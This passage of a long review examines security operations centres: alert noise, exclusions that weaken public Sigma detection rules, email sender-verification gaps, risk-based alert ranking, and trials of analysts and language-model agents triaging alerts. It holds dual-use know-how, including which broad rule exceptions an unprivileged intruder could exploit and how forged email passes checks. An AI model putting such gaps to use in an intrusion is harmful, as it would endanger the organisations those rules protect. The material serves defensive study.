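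The 7 million benign triggers came largely from the organization's own activity. Security firms that the center had hired to test its defenses caused 2.7 million of them, and another 2.5 million were messages about faults in the logging system. Some causes were hard to trace even with the SOC's help. The most persistent supposed attacker, an address active on 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking router.

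The data come from one SOC with an unusually open network, where a login from another continent is normal, and they exclude alerts from endpoint tools. The proportions may be quite different at a bank with a closed network.

### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

The phrase in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' interview study comes from a lead analyst's estimate that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The researchers conclude that the analyst was referring mostly to benign triggers. In their small preliminary survey, ten people also reported how many of the alerts they handled were genuine. One said one in 100, and another said 50 in 200.

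Yang and colleagues' data show how all these people could be right, depending on what counts as a genuine alert. If only successful attacks count, 99.99% of the research center's alerts were false. If failed attempts also count, because a real attacker was behind them, at least 27% were genuine. A vendor that advertises a reduction in false positives can choose whichever definition suits it.

Some of the false alarms described in the interviews came from crude rules. One SOC had a customer that sold folding side tables, and every sale set off an alarm for an attack on its database, apparently because "drop table" is a database command that deletes data. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because it also caught real attacks. In another SOC, analysts investigated a surge of unusual network traffic before they learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.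 The networking team, which sat beside them, didn't know about it either.

Six analysts in the study said a strength of SIEMs was that they could look across events and platforms, which helped them investigate. Six also complained that people still have to filter out the false positives.

### Where the noise comes from

*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 million alerts that the network monitor Suricata raised over about 13 months at two customers of a commercial SOC, a large educational institution and an IT company. A few rules caused most of the alerts, and most rules never raised one. The SOC's incident reports listed 42 incidents over the same period, roughly one for every 700,000 alerts.

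They inspected 54 of the noisiest rules, interviewed two experienced rule designers, and arrived at six principles for writing better ones. They then tested statistically which principles went with less unnecessary work. Three faults stood out:

- Some rules look for a stand-in for the attack, such as something that often accompanies it, instead of the attack itself.
- Some don't limit how often they may raise the same alert.
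- Some don't distinguish an attack that succeeded from one that failed.

The last of these would account for many alerts at the research center, where more than a quarter recorded failed attempts.

Each fault lies within a single tool, and Teuwen and colleagues found that engineers could fix the noisy rules with features Suricata already has. They applied the principles in the SOC and reduced its workload without losing coverage. However, one principle, writing rules around general features of an attack so that variants don't slip past, made more work for analysts. A rule that matches one known malicious address raises few false alerts but misses the attacker after a change of address. Even so, such specific rules contributed most to detecting the 42 incidents.

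The incident list may be incomplete. The SOC believed that it had missed nothing within its remit because no customer had complained of a missed incident, but customers couldn't have complained about intrusions that they hadn't discovered either.

### How fatigue turns into a lasting gap

The quickest way to silence a noisy rule is to add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alert. Teuwen and colleagues consider exclusions good practice, and found that most of the rules the SOC had acquired from outside probably used them too little. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied what happens to exclusions after they are added.

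Companies keep their detection rules secret, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used SigmaHQ, a public collection of more than 3,000 rules in the Sigma format, which many organizations convert for use in their own SIEMs. The collection preserves every change since December 2016. One rule, for example, looks for programs that read the memory in which Windows keeps login credentials. In November 2021, after a standard Windows program had caused false alarms, a maintainer added a one-line exception that made the rule ignore it.

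Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote a program that compared successive versions of each rule and recorded a new exclusion when the rule's exceptions grew but its coverage didn't. Across 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. About 31% of the additions, including the one in the example, only lengthened an existing list. Earlier research couldn't detect these additions because it compared the structure of rules.

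To check the program, one of the two researchers reviewed 120 revisions by hand, 27 of which were too ambiguous to label. There was no second rater. Based on these labels, 83% of the exclusions the program detected were correct, and it appeared to have found about 91% of those that existed. Errors of this size could change the ratio somewhat but could hardly reverse it.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force three years after a maintainer adds them. They used a standard method from medical statistics that accounts for exclusions too recent to have been followed for three years. Maintainers made 76% of their removals within a year of adding the exclusion. The median rule was already 16 months old when it gained an exclusion, so maintainers don't add exclusions only while first adjusting new rules.

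If maintainers weighed the consequences, they would presumably return sooner to exclusions in rules that have no backup, but there is no sign that they do. Of the 329 attack techniques that the collection covers, 84 have only one rule. Among exclusions whose rules carried technique labels, 63 of the 71 in a technique's only rule (89%) were still in place, compared with 1,093 of the 1,268 for techniques with several rules (86%). The difference is well within chance (p = 0.49), though with only 71 exclusions in the smaller group, the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

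Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest a reason, though they didn't measure it. People review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion removes the alerts that might have prompted someone to reconsider the exclusion. The maintainers' notes support the idea that false alarms drive the exclusions. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 31% of the notes on changes that added exclusions, compared with 3% of the notes on changes that didn't change the exceptions.

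Alert fatigue is temporary, but it has a lasting effect when it leads someone to add an exclusion to a detection rule. An analyst who skims the queue on a bad day may read it carefully the next morning, but excluded activity produces no alert to read. Everyone who downloads the rule also gets the exclusion, including companies that never had the program that caused the noise.

Some exceptions are much easier to exploit than others. Of those that name a file or folder, 64% would also cover a program planted by an intruder without special privileges, who would often only need to give it the right filename. Another 33% cover protected system folders, which an intruder can't write to without first gaining more control. One rule detects a component that ransomware often loads just before it encrypts files. In October 2022 it gained an exception for everything in the Program Files folder, with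 a comment asking users to replace this with the specific programs they run. The exception was unchanged more than three years later.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose a review date for each exclusion and an automatic warning when an exclusion affects the only rule for a technique. They also suggest starting reviews with the 12% of file exceptions that are broad and open to an intruder without privileges. A program could do most of this sorting from the text of the rules.

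Risk-based alerting is another remedy. A SOC could keep a noisy rule's matches out of the analysts' queue but still send them to the program that adds up weak signals. An exclusion written into the rule, by contrast, discards the matches before any joining layer can use them.

The study examined public rules, so it doesn't establish what any company runs. Some companies change the rules they download, and some have other tools that cover the same techniques. The volunteers who maintain SigmaHQ also respond to complaints from many organizations, which could lead them to add more exclusions than a single SOC would need. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran observed no attacks, so the number of intruders who have used these exceptions is unknown.

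### How much of the harm comes from boundaries

Each of these studies of records covered one kind of rule, and the Sigma rules that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied check one log entry at a time. Such data can show how noisy a tool is but are unlikely to reveal an attack visible only across several tools. The vendors' surveys asked about consoles and integration, so complaints about fragmentation were to be expected. The 11 successful attacks that overlapped with Yang and colleagues' alert data are more useful than either source for weighing noise within tools against gaps between them.

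The network monitor detected seven of the 11 incidents. The SOC learned of the other four from users or other sources, such as a mailing list of network administrators. In all four, the intruder had taken over a legitimate account. One intruder installed software that used the center's servers to generate cryptocurrency, and the SOC then wrote a network rule to detect that behavior. When someone with an internal account later did something similar, the new rule raised a single alert on a day with nearly 25,000 others, and the SOC caught it. Improving the existing tool was enough to detect the behavior, so the earlier miss wasn't a boundary gap.

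In the remaining three attacks, the intruder stole a few documents or credentials, or sent a small number of deceptive emails. A login monitor or an email filter might have recorded the missing evidence, so these may have been correlation gaps. Three in 11 is 27%, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 57%, and even 10% would matter to a company with valuable data.

Alert volume did more of the damage that these researchers could measure. It took up the SOC's time every day, and for years it led maintainers to weaken their rules. If the research center had applied the lists of known scanners, testers and special servers that Yang and colleagues later compiled, in addition to its blocking router, only real attacks and alerts of unknown cause would have remained, about 5,900 a day instead of 25,000. But compiling the lists took a lot of manual work with two SOC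 analysts, and 5,900 alerts a day is still about 650 for each team member, which is far too many.

The problems of volume and boundaries also overlap more than they seem to. The alerts about hired testers were noise only because the network monitor had no access to the testing schedule. That is a boundary problem too, but between a tool and the rest of the organization, and a vendor's integrated platform won't close that gap unless somebody enters the schedule. If the facts exist only in one employee's memory, as with the undocumented scanner, neither a fixed program nor a language model can look them up, and somebody has to ask.

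Joining alerts can also reduce their volume. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) tested a model that combines weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and it identified all 592 attacks in the data with only two false positives. That is a strong result for a narrow system, but such a model would have had little from the network monitor to combine in the three quiet attacks at the research center. The monitor raised no alerts for two of them and only two irrelevant alerts for the third.

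## Laboratory tests of boundary gaps and of narrow methods that close them

Unlike incident investigators and SOC staff, laboratory researchers carry out the attack themselves, so they know what the tools should have found. Some have looked for attacks that get past tools working as designed, and others have tested programs that combine the tools' output. So far they have shown more convincingly that gaps exist between tools than that any particular program closes them.

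### Email checks that disagree about the sender

Email was originally designed with no way to verify the "From" line, so anyone can type any address into it. Providers have since added three checks. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server attaches a cryptographic signature. Neither verifies the "From" line, so a third, DMARC, compares the domain in that line with the domain that SPF or DKIM verified.

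An email carries several sender names, much as a letter has a return address on the envelope and a letterhead inside. The checks protect the reader only if every program along the way agrees on which name to verify and which to display. Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020), in *Composition Kills*, tested whether the programs agree. The tests covered ten email providers that ran all three checks, including Gmail, Outlook.com, Yahoo and iCloud, and 19 mail programs, nine installed and ten web-based. They assumed that the impersonated company had set up its side of the checks correctly and that the provider rejected mail that failed DMARC. A forgery counted as successful only if the server accepted the message as genuine and the mail program displayed the impersonated sender.

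Even under these favorable conditions, Chen and colleagues found 18 types of forgery that worked. At six of the ten providers, the checks inside the provider's server were inconsistent. At all ten, a forged message could also succeed because the server verified one address and the mail program displayed another, or because a genuine signature still appeared valid on an altered message. Every mail program was vulnerable to at least some of the attacks. Chen and colleagues concluded that for many of the forgeries, even a careful security professional using Gmail couldn't confidently tell that the message was fake.

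Email is the clearest known case of an interpretation gap. Many of the failures came from features that worked as intended and were harmless until combined. For example, programmers often make mail software tolerant of badly formed messages so that legitimate mail gets through, but two programs may repair the same malformed line differently. A message can pass through at least six components on its way to the reader, usually from several developers, and improving any one of them wouldn't make it agree with the others.

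The repairs that Chen and colleagues propose don't need much intelligence. In one, the server would read the message and pass its conclusion to the mail program, which would display that conclusion without reading the message again. But Chen and colleagues warn that adding another security component can make matters worse, and they found cases where an added filter created a new disagreement. The warning also applies to a joining layer, because it is an added component that reads other programs' output.

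Chen and colleagues searched for messages that would cause trouble, so their counts show that the gaps existed but not how often criminals used them.

### What has been fixed since 2020

Gmail fixed two of the attacks immediately after receiving the report, Zoho changed its servers, and iCloud, Tutanota and the mail program Thunderbird said they were working on repairs. Microsoft disregarded the report because the attacks relied on deceiving people, which it didn't count as a security flaw. Yahoo mistook the report for a complaint about misconfigured domain records. The Russian provider Mail.ru considered blocking messages with ambiguous addresses but found that too many genuine messages had unusual headers, the same trade-off a SOC faces with a noisy rule.

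In 2020 some SPF and DMARC programs disagreed about which of two sender names SPF had verified. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (edited by Herr and Levine, 2026), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in May 2026, replaces the old DMARC standard and specifies which of the two names counts. This removes one source of disagreement for developers who follow the new text, but it doesn't change programs already installed. The new standard also deliberately leaves out some deceptions, such as a false name displayed beside a genuine address.

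According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Authenticated SMTP users may spoof other identities* (2025), mail programs still differ in how they read a "From" line with more than one address, and a sender can exploit this to impersonate someone else. The center, which coordinates the repair of software flaws, contacted 56 vendors. It listed Microsoft as affected and seven vendors as unaffected. Google said it was planning changes, and the status of most of the others was unknown.

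Fastmail, one of the seven, said its system recognizes such messages and marks them for quarantine. In Fastmail's own tests, though, other signals sometimes outweighed the mark when the system combined the evidence, and the message reached the inbox.

Attachments have a similar problem. *Inbox Invasion*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, presented a systematic test of whether scanners and mail programs read attachments the same way. *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* (Chen, 2026) describes how a company's scanner may miss an attachment that the recipient's mail program then displays. The document is advice for people who run mail servers, not a standard, and was due to expire in September 2026.

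### How a fixed program joins records

Email programs need to interpret a single message the same way, while a layer that joins security alerts has to reconcile records of people, machines and times from many tools. It usually does this in five steps.

It begins by converting all the records to one format. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a project that several technology and security companies started in 2022, defines common names and categories, so that every login, for example, becomes the same type of event. A shared schema removes differences in labels, but it can't guarantee that two vendors mean the same thing by the same field, just as the email programs followed shared standards and still disagreed.

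Next, the program matches records to a person or machine. The login monitor may identify an employee by email address, the endpoint detector by the laptop's name, and the network monitor by a numerical address that the office network assigns to the laptop for the day. So the program needs a table of who uses each laptop and a log of which laptop had each address and when. Without the address log, it may attribute one employee's alerts to whoever used the address the day before.

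It then converts the times to one clock and treats events within a chosen window, such as an hour, as related. A window that slides with the alerts avoids splitting related events at the hour mark. Some records arrive late, so a program that closes its window too soon will miss them.

The last two steps score each alert in light of the others in its window and then rank the alerts. In their test of risk-based alerting, Uetz and colleagues replaced the usual threshold with a ranked list, so analysts could start at the top and work down until they ran out of time.

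### A test of risk-based alerting

Security staff have praised risk-based alerting for years. One organization reported 80% fewer alerts, but in a talk at a conference held by Splunk, which sells software for the method. In September 2026 Uetz and colleagues published the first systematic test. They collected 12 scoring rules from practitioners' documents and talks, reduced ten of them to three general ideas, and added two of their own. They tried the five resulting rules on eight sets of alerts where they knew which ones came from an attack.

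The table lists each rule's average share of the combined score and its average AUROC when used alone with its best time window. AUROC measures how well a method ranks true alerts above false ones.

| Rule | An alert scores higher if | Average weight | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | The author of the detection rule rated it as more serious | 12% | 0.72 |
| Accumulation | The same machine set off many alerts within a minute | 24% | 0.81 |
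| Variety | The same machine set off many different detection rules within an hour | 44% | 0.87 |
| Rarity | Alerts of this type were rare that day | 10% | 0.48 |
| Irregularity | Alerts of this type didn't recur on a schedule | 10% | 0.57 |

Suppose an unfamiliar administration program sets off a medium-severity alert on a laptop that has set off several other rules in the same hour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the alert might score 0.5 for severity, 0.6 for accumulation, 0.9 for variety, 0.8 for rarity and 0.7 for irregularity, for a weighted average of 0.75. A nightly backup might set off an alert that scores 0.75 for severity but only 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on the other four, for an average of 0.37. A SOC that sorted by severity would open the backup alert first, whereas the weighted average ranks it well below the laptop alert.

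AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a list of seven alerts has true ones in first and third place and false ones in the other five. There are ten pairs of one true and one false alert. The first true alert ranks above all five false ones and the second ranks above four, so the AUROC is 9/10, or 0.9. A random order gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1.

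The combination of all five rules had a mean AUROC of 0.92 across the eight datasets, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. It did better than severity on six datasets and worse on two, where severity was already almost perfect. Rarity and irregularity alone did not do measurably better than chance. The program handled 413 alerts a second on one thread of a desktop processor, a rate of nearly 36 million a day.

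Uetz and colleagues calculated how this would affect a SOC that can review only a tenth of its alerts. In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 network alerts came from the attack. The top tenth of the combined ranking included 43 of them, while the top tenth by severity would have included about 29. In another dataset, 51 of 1,819 alerts were true alerts. The top tenth of the combined ranking included 50 of them, compared with about 8 for the severity ranking.

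Uetz and colleagues describe the method as needing no training data, which is only partly right. The rules are not trained, but the weights have to be set. For each dataset, they averaged the weights that had worked best on the other seven, and finding those weights required labeled alerts. In three pairs of datasets, both came from the same simulated attack, recorded by two different tools, so the dataset under test was sometimes not entirely new. This probably had little effect, because there are only five weights. When they tuned the weights on each dataset itself, the mean rose to 0.97, which suggests how much a SOC might gain by labeling its own alerts.

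### From a good ranking to a useful one

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, so it is easy to compare across datasets but also easy to overrate. At an AUROC of 0.92, a true alert ranks below 8% of the false alerts on average. If the method performed equally well on the nearly 14,000 daily alerts left to the research center that Yang and colleagues studied, about 1,100 false alerts would rank above a typical true one, compared with about 3,900 at an AUROC of 0.72. This is a big improvement, but 1,100 is still far more than nine people could investigate. The test data were also easier, because true alerts made up between 0.5% and 98% of each dataset, compared with the 0.01% measured at the research center.

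Timing matters even more for stopping an intruder. The combined program scores an alert using events both before and after it, so with a one-hour window it has to wait 30 minutes to rank the alert properly. When Uetz and colleagues let the program use only earlier events, as it must to give an immediate warning, its mean AUROC dropped from 0.92 to 0.75, barely better than ranking by severity. They call this tradeoff manageable. It seems acceptable for a slow intrusion, where a half-hour wait does little harm, but an attack like the one on Azure in June 2026, in which the destruction took about seven minutes, would be over before the better ranking was ready.

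The datasets had other limits. Seven of the eight came from test networks with simulated employees, and the shortest lasted 11 minutes. The eighth covered nearly six days of normal work on 44 servers at a real company, where the researchers staged an attack. The program ranked the alerts from this dataset almost perfectly, so the simulated datasets were not necessarily easier.

The most important limitation for the question of boundary gaps is that each dataset came from one security system. Uetz and colleagues separated the alerts by tool because computer-based and network-based tools need different settings. Most alerts lacked a user name, so the program grouped them by machine name for one type of tool and by network address for the other. It therefore combined weak signals over time and across rules, but never across tools. One of the rules they collected from practitioners adds risk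 when several kinds of source report the same person or machine. The variety rule is based partly on this idea, but it was tested on only one source at a time.

In an eight-day simulated espionage attack, the network monitor raised about 130,000 alerts, of which two came from the attack. Uetz and colleagues left them out because two true alerts are too few for a stable result. This omission suggests how hard the full test would be. A joining layer in a real company would receive both true alerts along with all the false ones, and the two would help only if it could tie them to a machine that the other tools had already flagged.

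An intruder who knows about risk-based alerting could also spread an attack's steps over a period longer than the program's window. Uetz and colleagues think this is harder than it sounds, because a single step often sets off several rules at once.

### Following cause and effect

Risk-based alerting finds events that happen close together but doesn't establish that one caused another. In the example of the crashing PDF reader, the new user account and the large data transfer, an administrator might have created the account while a backup sent the data. A provenance graph can distinguish this kind of coincidence from an attack. It maps cause and effect using the operating system's records. Its points are running programs, files and network connections, and each arrow shows that one of them acted on another. A single path connects all three events if the PDF reader started a program that created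 the account and then sent the data, but not if the events were unrelated.

An analyst or a program can start from an alert and follow the graph's arrows backwards to find how the intruder got in, then forwards to find what else the intruder touched. Two systems from 2019 showed how to automate this. HOLMES matched the records against patterns for typical steps of an intrusion and raised an alarm when enough matched steps were connected in the graph. NoDoze ranked alerts that other tools had already raised. It scored each event in the chain around an alert by how unusual it was for that organization, so an alert with a familiar history ranked low.

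Later systems have mostly replaced hand-written patterns with machine learning. CAPTAIN, published in 2025, keeps the rules but adjusts their settings automatically. Ndichu and colleagues report that it was faster than fixed rules and raised fewer false alarms. It is still narrow AI because it analyzes only operating system records.

The main technical problem is dependency explosion. A web browser that stays open all day might receive data from 1,000 addresses and save 50 files. The operating system records only that the browser did both, so each file appears to depend on every earlier connection. That gives up to 50,000 possible links when only 50 are real. If another long-running program then reads some of those files, the number of possible links multiplies again. NoDoze shrank its graphs by more than 99%, and DEPCOMM, a 2022 system, shrank its graphs by 97.5%. Ndichu and colleagues point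 out that DEPCOMM's summaries can hide rare attack paths.

Missing records cause the opposite problem, because one missing link can split an intrusion into two halves that each look harmless. But collecting every record uses computing resources. One system, WATSON, used 7–8% of each computer's processing power.

The graphs also tend to stop at the boundaries this report examines. An operating system can record that a program connected to a cloud service, but not which files the account then opened there. To continue the path, somebody has to match the connection to a login and the login to the cloud service's own log. Risk-based alerting has the same matching problem. Several of these systems analyze one computer at a time and don't connect events on different machines.

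### How much of this has been tried in a working SOC

Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 studies of AI for handling alerts, published between 2015 and 2026, by the strength of their evidence. They gave the highest grade to studies that used real SOC data or took place in a working SOC, the middle grade to tests on public datasets or realistic simulations, and the lowest to studies with limited data or no measurements.

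| Task | Real SOC data or use | Public datasets or realistic simulations | Limited evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out false alerts | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Ranking alerts | 2 | 19 | 5 | 26 |
| Correlating alerts and reconstructing attacks | 0 | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Assisting analysts with language models | 2 | 11 | 7 | 20 |

None of the 30 studies of correlation, the task closest to closing boundary gaps, received the highest grade. Ndichu and colleagues describe 11 of the best-known studies in detail, and nine of those used the same set of recordings, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, released in 2018. The recordings come mostly from systems like Linux. The methods have therefore had little testing on Windows endpoint tools, online office software or cloud logs, where most of a typical company's domain boundaries lie.

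The zero results partly from how the studies were classified. DeepCASE, one of the filtering studies, groups related events from the same machine, which is also a form of correlation. It reduced analysts' workload by about 90% on a real company's data. The model that Roelofs and colleagues tested on a large company's alerts also combined weak signals. So narrow joining has some evidence from real organizations, but much less than one would expect from the number of published systems.

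The grades have weaknesses too. No study had a second, independent grader. Some of the people who wrote the survey had also co-written four of the nine studies with the highest grade, although colleagues without a conflict graded those four. The survey also acknowledges that researchers seldom publish failures. By the same standard, the test of risk-based alerting would probably get the middle grade, since only one of its eight datasets came from a working company.

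A method that scores well in the laboratory may do worse on another network. For example, a program can learn that a particular server is always harmless because it was the company's own scanner in the training data, but that rule would be wrong on any other network. Only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment. Few studies included an attacker who adapts to the method. In one that did, R-CAID, the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.94.

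### A product test that reaches the cloud

MITRE regularly invites security companies to defend a test network while its staff imitate a known group of intruders. It describes the intruders' actions with ATT&CK, its public catalog of attack techniques. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that eleven companies took part in the 2025 round, including CrowdStrike, Sophos and Trend Micro. The staff imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state-sponsored group Mustang Panda.

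The Scattered Spider attack was the first in these tests to include a cloud intrusion, according to SC Media. Sophos says it ran across Windows, Linux and Amazon's cloud service, and involved deceiving employees and misusing their accounts. Unlike the risk-based alerting test, this test therefore exposed products to a single attack that crossed domains.

Several participants announced that they had detected 100% of the attack. MITRE doesn't rank participants, and the companies choose which figures to advertise. Sophos's chart counts how many of the attack's small steps each product detected and how many it also identified by technique. Neither figure measures whether the product connected the login, the laptop and the cloud account, so a product could score perfectly on both and still leave an analyst with dozens of separate alerts. The results are therefore better evidence about coverage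 gaps than about correlation gaps.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the first public test to follow an intruder into the cloud, saying that taking part required too many resources. The test therefore has no results for Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, which are among the main sellers of platforms marketed as joining these domains.

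## Trials of human analysts and general-purpose models as the joining layer

In most security teams an analyst still joins the records by hand. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) draws on the 14 months two doctoral researchers spent as first-tier analysts in a large university's SOC. For a typical alert, an analyst looked up the outside address in a reputation service, searched the SIEM for the internal address that had contacted it, used an address log to find the machine, and searched a device register for the owner. Each system had its own login and query format, so analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of it deciding whether alerts were real.

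The job therefore has two parts, fetching records and judging them. A fixed program could do much of the fetching, at least for alerts that always need the same lookups. The case for a general-purpose model rests mainly on the judging, and on choosing what to fetch next when the usual lookups aren't enough to reach a judgment.

### Analysts who work with an AI assistant

The most careful trial of people with AI help is about email. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Bono works at Microsoft. The 167 professional analysts each judged 25 real emails, and their pay depended on speed and accuracy. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

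- 52 analysts worked without AI on a queue in random order.
- 56 received the emails that the agent had flagged first, along with its verdicts and reasons.
- 59 received the emails in the agent's order, but didn't know that an AI was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added some. He labeled some malicious emails harmless and some harmless emails malicious, with a plausible reason for each verdict. Each queue contained one error of each kind.

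In normal use the product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts read only the rest. Bono calculated that, in this arrangement, analysts with an error-free agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. They would find 3.1 times as many if the queue held more malicious emails and the agent caught 80% of them, with 80% of the emails it flagged being malicious. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught and reaches 1 only when both are perfect, would rise from 0.53 to 0.93 with the error-free agent and to 0.77 with the imperfect one.

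In both scenarios, about 83% of the gain in speed came from skipping emails the agent had cleared, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations.

The invented errors misled analysts who could read the agent's verdicts. They missed 46% of the malicious emails the agent had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17% of such emails. Bono concludes that there is little point in having analysts review what the agent clears, since they tend to agree with it. But the misled analysts still caught 54% of those emails, which nobody reads under the product's normal arrangement. Out of 100 malicious emails, a fallible agent would pass 80 to analysts, who would confirm about 70. The control group found 79 out of 100. In a trial of this size the difference could be chance, but a company that adopts the product might want someone who hasn't seen the verdicts to reread a sample of the cleared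 emails.

The second randomized trial, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), compared analysts with and without the product of Dropzone AI, which sells automated alert investigation. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), each of 148 participants investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorized access to a storage area in Amazon's cloud and one about a burst of failed logins. The control group used the ordinary Amazon and Microsoft tools. The AI group finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster.

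The accuracy figures are less clear because the sources differ. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) press release reports that the AI group's accuracy was 22% higher on the first alert and 29% higher on the second. Virtualization Review reports 97% against 86% on the first and 85% against 81% on the second, which are relative gains of only 13% and 5%. The difference may reflect different scoring methods, and the smaller gains are safer to rely on.

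The Alliance also found that work became less complete between the first alert and the second, by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the AI group, and took this as a sign that the AI group resisted fatigue better. Two alerts are unlikely to tire an analyst, and the second may have been harder. Dropzone AI is a member of the Alliance and supported the project, though the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content. The manual group had to fetch its own records, so a fixed program that fetched them automatically might have produced part of the gain in speed.

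Neither trial required anyone to connect one domain with another. One involved only email, and in the other, the storage alert was unrelated to the failed logins.

### What analysts ask for when nobody tells them

Analysts with free access to a language model seldom ask it for a verdict. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts wrote over ten months at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' security. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of what they were looking at. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analyzed eSentire's data, reports that the model was GPT-4 and that only 4% of requests asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. Ndichu and colleagues report that 31% of the queries were about what commands meant and 22% were about writing or editing text.

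CSIRO takes this as evidence that language models support analysts without replacing them, but it only shows a preference in one company, among people who knew that GPT-4 could be wrong. Use was also light, at about seven queries per analyst per month (3,090 in total). The study had no control group and didn't measure whether the answers led to better decisions.

Banstola and colleagues went further and built an agent that makes the analyst's lookups itself and drafts the closing report. The agent used a model hosted inside the university and could read records but not change anything. Experienced analysts used it voluntarily for the last four months. They reused its output in their reports in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket. The estimate compares measured times with the analysts' recollections of how long manual work takes.

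Adoption rose when the agent attached screenshots of each lookup, because analysts could then check its evidence at a glance. The high rate of reuse could mean that the drafts were right or that analysts accepted wrong ones, as some did in Bono's trial. Without planted errors, nobody can tell which.

### Language models that investigate alone

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had a model investigate alerts without an analyst. They built ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays the logs of a four-day intrusion on a test network through a working SIEM. For each alert, the model had to choose what to search for and then dismiss the alert or escalate it to a person. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack. They tested GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, with its work organized in five common ways.

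| Method | What the model does | Attack alerts missed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 (40%) |
| Self-Refine | Decides, then reviews and revises its own decision | 115 (51%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in the light of the last result | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority decision | 122 (54%) |
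| Chain-of-Verification | Decides, then writes and answers questions to check the decision | 158 (70%) |

The simplest method performed best and cost the least. Self-review made the results worse overall: Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

Empty search results explain many of the misses. When ReAct found no records, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result is weak evidence of innocence, since the search may have covered the wrong hour or used the wrong name. If the storage log in the running example identifies accounts by number, this interpretation gap means that a search for the employee's email address will find nothing, however many files the thief has copied.

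Across the five methods, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals of harmless alerts and 211 mistaken dismissals of attacks. Dismissing an alert after an empty search was therefore right about four times in five, but the habit looks sound because most alerts are harmless.

The methods also missed different attacks, and together the five escalated 199 of the 225 (88%). A fixed rule that escalated every alert escalated by at least one method would therefore have caught far more attacks than the best method alone. It would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts, sending 27% of the sample to analysts. Detection theory predicts this trade-off for an "any detector" rule.

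### A structure with a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work among four components:

1. The Strategist chooses searches and commits to a proposed decision, citing its evidence.
2. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches and writes the results to a permanent record.
3. The Adversary receives the decision and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or missing evidence.
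4. The Judge weighs both sides and either decides or asks for another round. It needs firmer evidence to dismiss an alert than the other five methods required.

In one case the Strategist proposed escalating seven logins by one employee within three minutes because they looked automated. The Adversary pointed out that all seven had succeeded and had come from one internal address, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

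AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of the whole sample, of which 18% were attacks. Almost all of the escalations were justified, since only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts reached an analyst. If the same error rate held for the 14,000 alerts a day left over at the research center that Yang and colleagues studied, AIDA would pass on about 160 false alerts a day. Nine people might cope with that. At 11 cents an alert, the model would cost about $1,500 a day.

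The debate between the components probably contributed less than the design suggests. The Judge overturned 31 decisions, and in every one the Strategist had chosen to escalate something harmless. These reversals caught no additional attacks, so all of the improvement in catching attacks came from the Strategist's searches. The Strategist is instructed to treat a search that returns nothing as inconclusive, which may be the change that mattered most. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone had an F1 score of 0.917 and the full system 0.952, a difference that could be due to chance.

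Scores on the same subset varied widely between models and depended little on size. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, matched GPT-4.1 at 0.952. The other four open-weight models scored between 0.098 and 0.777, though two of them were many times larger than Qwen.

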